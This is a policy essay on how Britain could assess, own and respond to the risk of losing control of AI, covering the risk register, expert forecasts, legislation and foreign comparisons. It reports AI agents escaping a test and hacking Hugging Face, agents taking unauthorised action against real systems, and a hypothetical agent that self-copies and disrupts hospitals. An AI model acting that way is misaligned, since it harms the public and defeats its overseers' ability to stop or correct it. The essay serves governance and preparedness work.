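Loss of control happens when an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it cannot stop or correct. The House of Lords Library says that experts have identified theoretical ways this could happen, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, has warned that the worst case could be "catastrophic, irreversible", according to a Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief.

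Much smaller incidents have already occurred. In July 2026 several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test that the American company OpenAI was running and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The chair of the Commons science committee described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute also recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

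### Whether the risk is in the register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) did not promise that it would. He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control.

The seven risks that the UK Government added in July 2026 do not include loss of control. The classified assessment may go further, but the public version includes AI only as a long-term trend and as something that makes other risks worse. The government gives the example of cyber-attacks, which AI makes faster and easier to launch. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) also omits loss of control from its account of long-term challenges, although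 it discusses AI's effects on jobs, cyber-attacks and fake news.

Whether loss of control is chronic or acute depends on how it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The government's method for chronic risks suits the gradual kind, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can't easily take them back. But an agent that spread through electricity companies' networks in one afternoon would be an acute emergency, and the chronic method would give planners no scenario to prepare for.

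An entry in one department's register does not by itself give the risk a reasonable worst-case scenario, a score that ministers can compare with a pandemic's, or a place in other departments' plans. The simplest way to fill this gap would be to keep gradual loss of control in the analysis of chronic risks and add sudden loss of control to the main assessment.

### How it might rank

Officials who added loss of control to a national risk assessment would first have to choose a time horizon. The British method looks further ahead for accidents than for malicious threats, and loss of control resembles both. Nobody intends it, as with an accident, but an AI system pursuing a goal might look for weaknesses and respond to countermeasures much as a malicious attacker would. The shorter horizon would also suit a fast-changing technology, though it would make the risk look less likely.

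Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a five-year period in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts conducted in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 AI risks and gave their reasons, and they could see each other's answers and revise their own. The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

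The experts gave "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, cyber-attack and self-copying, a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). That chance would score 4 for likelihood on the British register. If much of the harm fell on the UK, the risk would score 5 for impact, putting it in the same cell as the "disease X" pandemic.

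That placement would be too confident. The category covers misuse by people and ordinary accidents as well as AI systems acting against human wishes, so the figure is not an estimate for loss of control specifically. The harm could also occur mostly abroad, and a $100 billion loss is far smaller than a global catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

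The estimates may be too high. The experts thought each of the 24 risks had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be over 70 per cent (1 − 0.95^24). The categories overlap a good deal, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still startlingly high.

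Officials can include the risk without accepting the forecast. Even if the experts' figure were 20 times too high for loss of control, the chance would still be about 1 per cent over five years, roughly 200 times the minimum in the older British method. Concern also extends beyond AI researchers. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of all survey respondents had worked for the US Defense Department.

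### Who owns prevention and response

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts who was most responsible for addressing each risk, based on who can address it, who ought to, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. Across the 24 risks, the experts assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. Companies therefore do much of the prevention, and the government's risk owner has to make sure they do it.

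In Britain, the AI Security Institute comes closest to working on prevention full time. It tests new models, studies whether they could evade control and distributes up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. But *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) described its role as building an evidence base to help the government understand the risks. Such a body can tell ministers that a model is dangerous but cannot keep it off the market. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised companies in October 2026 not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he named no penalty for ignoring the advice.

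The department that should own prevention has also changed. Andy Burnham's government disbanded the science department, which sponsored the institute and kept the AI risk register, and created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* quotes a peer, Lionel Tarassenko, who expected the reorganisation to take a year and called 12 months "an eternity in AI". At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the old department.

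Responsibility for the response is even less clear. In February 2026, an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the institute's research but named no coordinating body. In October, the government said that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) acknowledges that such an incident could spread faster and further than those the government is designed to handle.

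Neither that announcement nor the prime minister's in November named a lead department for a loss-of-control emergency. The Cabinet Office would probably take charge, because it leads when a crisis affects the whole system and can step in when leadership is unclear. That would provide a leader for the first hours of a response, but a department with no formal responsibility has little reason to spend years preparing for such an emergency.

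### Which minister answers

Three ministers could plausibly answer to Parliament for this risk. Narayan attends Cabinet and has a post in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. Jarvis, now Security Minister, answered the question about the register. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question him, that he would set up and chair an AI Cabinet Committee.

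The committee gives AI the high-level attention that reformers have long wanted for resilience in general, but it has the usual weakness of depending on one person's time and interest. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the committee will "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so its members will have to decide what to do when a restriction would slow investment.

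In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what companies have to report after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish the answer. A Cabinet minister whose main subject is AI is a good person to ask, provided he is responsible for the emergency plan as well as AI policy.

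### Who gives expert advice

The AI Security Institute employs people who can test the most advanced models, so ministers do not have to rely on companies' descriptions. Its directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 to brief him on the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). After speaking to the institute and to the heads of AI companies, Burnham warned that AI could soon develop with little or no human involvement and improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

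Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter, which it did the next day, but a prime minister who dislikes the advice could choose not to have it published. The institute is part of the government and lacks the legal protection that the Office for Budget Responsibility has. A legal duty for the institute to report to Parliament once or twice a year would make its advice harder to suppress.

Outsiders can speak more freely but have less information. The institute's 19 test incidents are another reason for outside scrutiny, because an organisation that releases dangerous agents onto real systems by mistake should not be the only judge of its safety procedures. Think tanks publish proposals, such as the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026), but ministers have no obligation to reply.

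### Plans and exercises

A plan for loss of control would have to cover events of very different severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Emergency planners can do most about bounded loss of control, where people might still contain the damage. A response plan would be useless in a strict loss of control, where nobody could ever regain control, so the government would have to prevent it.

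Suppose an AI agent steals passwords, copies itself to rented computers in several countries and starts to disrupt British hospitals. The table lists the obvious measures, most of which depend on people outside the government.

| Measure | Who could take it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the agent's access to its AI model | The developer | Impossible if the agent runs its own copy |
| Shut down the computers it uses | Cloud companies | Some may be abroad or hard to identify |
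| Isolate infected networks | Hospitals and their IT suppliers | Isolation also stops useful services |
| Work without AI and online systems | Hospital staff | They need paper procedures and practice |
| Warn other countries | Diplomats and security agencies | Few agreed channels for this kind of incident |

Ministers may not be able to order the first two. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for a law firm, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. The government could draft emergency powers in advance, as it is doing for pandemics. It would have to decide who could use them and how quickly a court could review their use, because shutting down a widely used AI service by mistake would disrupt hospitals and businesses.

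The response plan is still at an early stage, since officials were working out in October how to respond at all. The national exercises the government has announced cover a pandemic and an attack on the UK. The Government Office for Science has published five scenarios for the future of AI, and *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes them as a way to make policy more robust. Such scenarios can show that a policy rests on a doubtful assumption, but they do not let people practise tasks such as isolating a hospital's network.

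Much of the new money is for cybersecurity, a related problem. The autumn Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham linked his wider programme to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had enabled. Stronger networks would keep out some runaway AI agents as well as human hackers, but they would not stop a company from building a system it could not control.

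### Legal duties

The government plans to introduce new duties mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill had reached report stage in the Commons by May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, but had still not passed at the end of November. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT suppliers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

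In October the government said it would explore changes to the Bill and the rules around it to deal with loss of control. It also said it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses because near misses are much more common than crashes. A British duty to report them would be unusual. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no such duty in California's 2025 law on advanced AI or the EU's AI Act.

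The government has not yet committed to these changes. When the prime minister's office described the Bill seven weeks later, it promised an amendment to review whether the rules should cover government services, but did not mention loss of control or near misses in connection with the Bill. Duties under the Bill would fall mainly on organisations that run essential services and their suppliers. A hospital might have to report an AI agent in its network, but the most useful early warnings come from developers' tests. To get those warnings, Parliament would have to place a duty on developers.

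Ministers have said they will legislate where needed, and in March Narayan added that they would do so on evidence of serious gaps. That rule is reasonable for most technology policy, but for a catastrophe without precedent, the clearest evidence of a gap might be the catastrophe itself. To legislate before it happens, ministers would need to accept weaker evidence, such as test results and near misses.

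### How the United States and the European Union compare

The United States has far more influence over developers because most of the leading ones are American, but its federal arrangements are also new. In October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Three major proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the news publication Transformer. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

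A regulator like this would have the power that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. But it would sit in a department whose main job is to promote American business, so Congress would need to protect its staff from pressure to approve a profitable model.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. These rules also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and under the Act as passed, the Commission could start fining companies in August 2026. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that companies following it must assess. The Act may be hard to enforce against powerful American firms, though. Anton Leicht, an analyst cited by Schwab and colleagues,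 argues that enforcement is politically fragile and that the EU has repeatedly delayed putting the Act into practice.

Few other governments have gone as far. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, without a frontier AI developer. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions had something in all four areas. But only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law, so many of those on assessing systemic risk are probably not legal duties. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required a developer to evaluate its models. Almost all the bodies that evaluated AI had no power to act on their findings, which is also true in Britain.

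Incident reporting is weak in many countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most countries did better at setting up institutions than at checking whether companies complied.

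### What makes AI difficult for the usual model

Companies know most about the hazard from advanced AI because they are creating it, whereas public laboratories can usually study a new disease and publish what they learn. Before his November announcement, Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, what they were seeing in their own research. They may well have answered candidly, but their companies compete with each other and have commercial reasons to play down some dangers. Government testers can check a finished model if the company gives them access. They learn much less about a model that a company is using only internally, even though loss of control could also begin with such a model.

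Experts also move between government and industry. Onwurah said Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he intended to remain chair of the public research agency ARIA after taking a lobbying role with Anthropic. Governments would lose much of the available expertise if they barred everyone with such links, so they need strict rules on which decisions these people can influence.

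AI also changes faster than officials can assess it. The 2026 register came out in the same month as the Hugging Face incident, and Burnham said in November that models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. Rolling updates to the classified assessment help, but someone still has to decide when to update the entry. The government could set triggers instead of dates. For example, officials would have to reassess the risk within weeks if a model copied itself to an outside computer during a test. Qiao and colleagues recommend a similar approach to releasing models, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

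The business and science department will want AI companies to invest in Britain, and it may also have to restrict them. Fukushima and BSE showed the harm that can result when one department both promotes and regulates an industry. The government's October announcement on AI risks listed growth and reindustrialisation as aims alongside protection. Ministers could leave promotion to the department and give an independent regulator the power to stop a release. The regulator could use the AI Security Institute's tests, and would need to pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff.

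Finally, the danger may start in another country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most leading developers are in the United States or China, where British ministers cannot inspect or license them. Leicht concludes that countries in this position should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Other researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues think that strict rules in a large market can influence the model itself, because building a separate version for each country would be expensive. This is more plausible for the EU than for the UK alone.

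Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which the UK will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Under his four proposed guardrails, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check developers' work, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good. The first three could become rules that inspectors can check. But an agreement would take time, and a developer in a country that refused to sign could still cause a global catastrophe.

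### Inside or outside the general risk system

The main argument for using the general system is that many of the consequences of losing control of AI would be familiar. Hospitals need backup power whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI agent has cut off the electricity. The general system would also give sudden loss of control a scenario, an owner and a score, so that ministers could weigh it against pandemics when they set budgets. Without that comparison, AI could get too much money while the prime minister is interested and too little afterwards. Britain already has an AI institute, a taskforce, a minister and a Cabinet committee, and each extra body makes it harder to know who is in charge.

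Critics of this approach can point out that, because governments plan for a reasonable worst case, the official scenario for loss of control might be a week of disruption in hospitals rather than an irreversible catastrophe. Most lead departments also know far more about handling emergencies than about supervising software companies. Ordinary plans are designed for hazards that do not react, but an AI system might adapt to the response or interfere with the computers and telephones that responders use.

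These objections are strongest for prevention, which needs technical specialists and legal power over developers. They are weaker for preparation, because a separate AI emergency system would have to rely on the same hospitals, power companies and local responders. It is probably best to give prevention to a specialist regulator, include the consequences in the national assessment, and have the Cabinet Office lead preparation and response. One named minister would have to answer for both, because otherwise each body could assume the other was watching for the first signs of trouble.

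A short exercise would show how far Britain is from this. Organisers could tell ministers on a Friday evening that an agent built abroad was spreading through hospital networks and that its developer was not answering the phone. Ministers would have to say who was in charge, which companies they could order to act and under what law. If they could not, the government would know which powers to add to the Bill while Parliament was still considering it.
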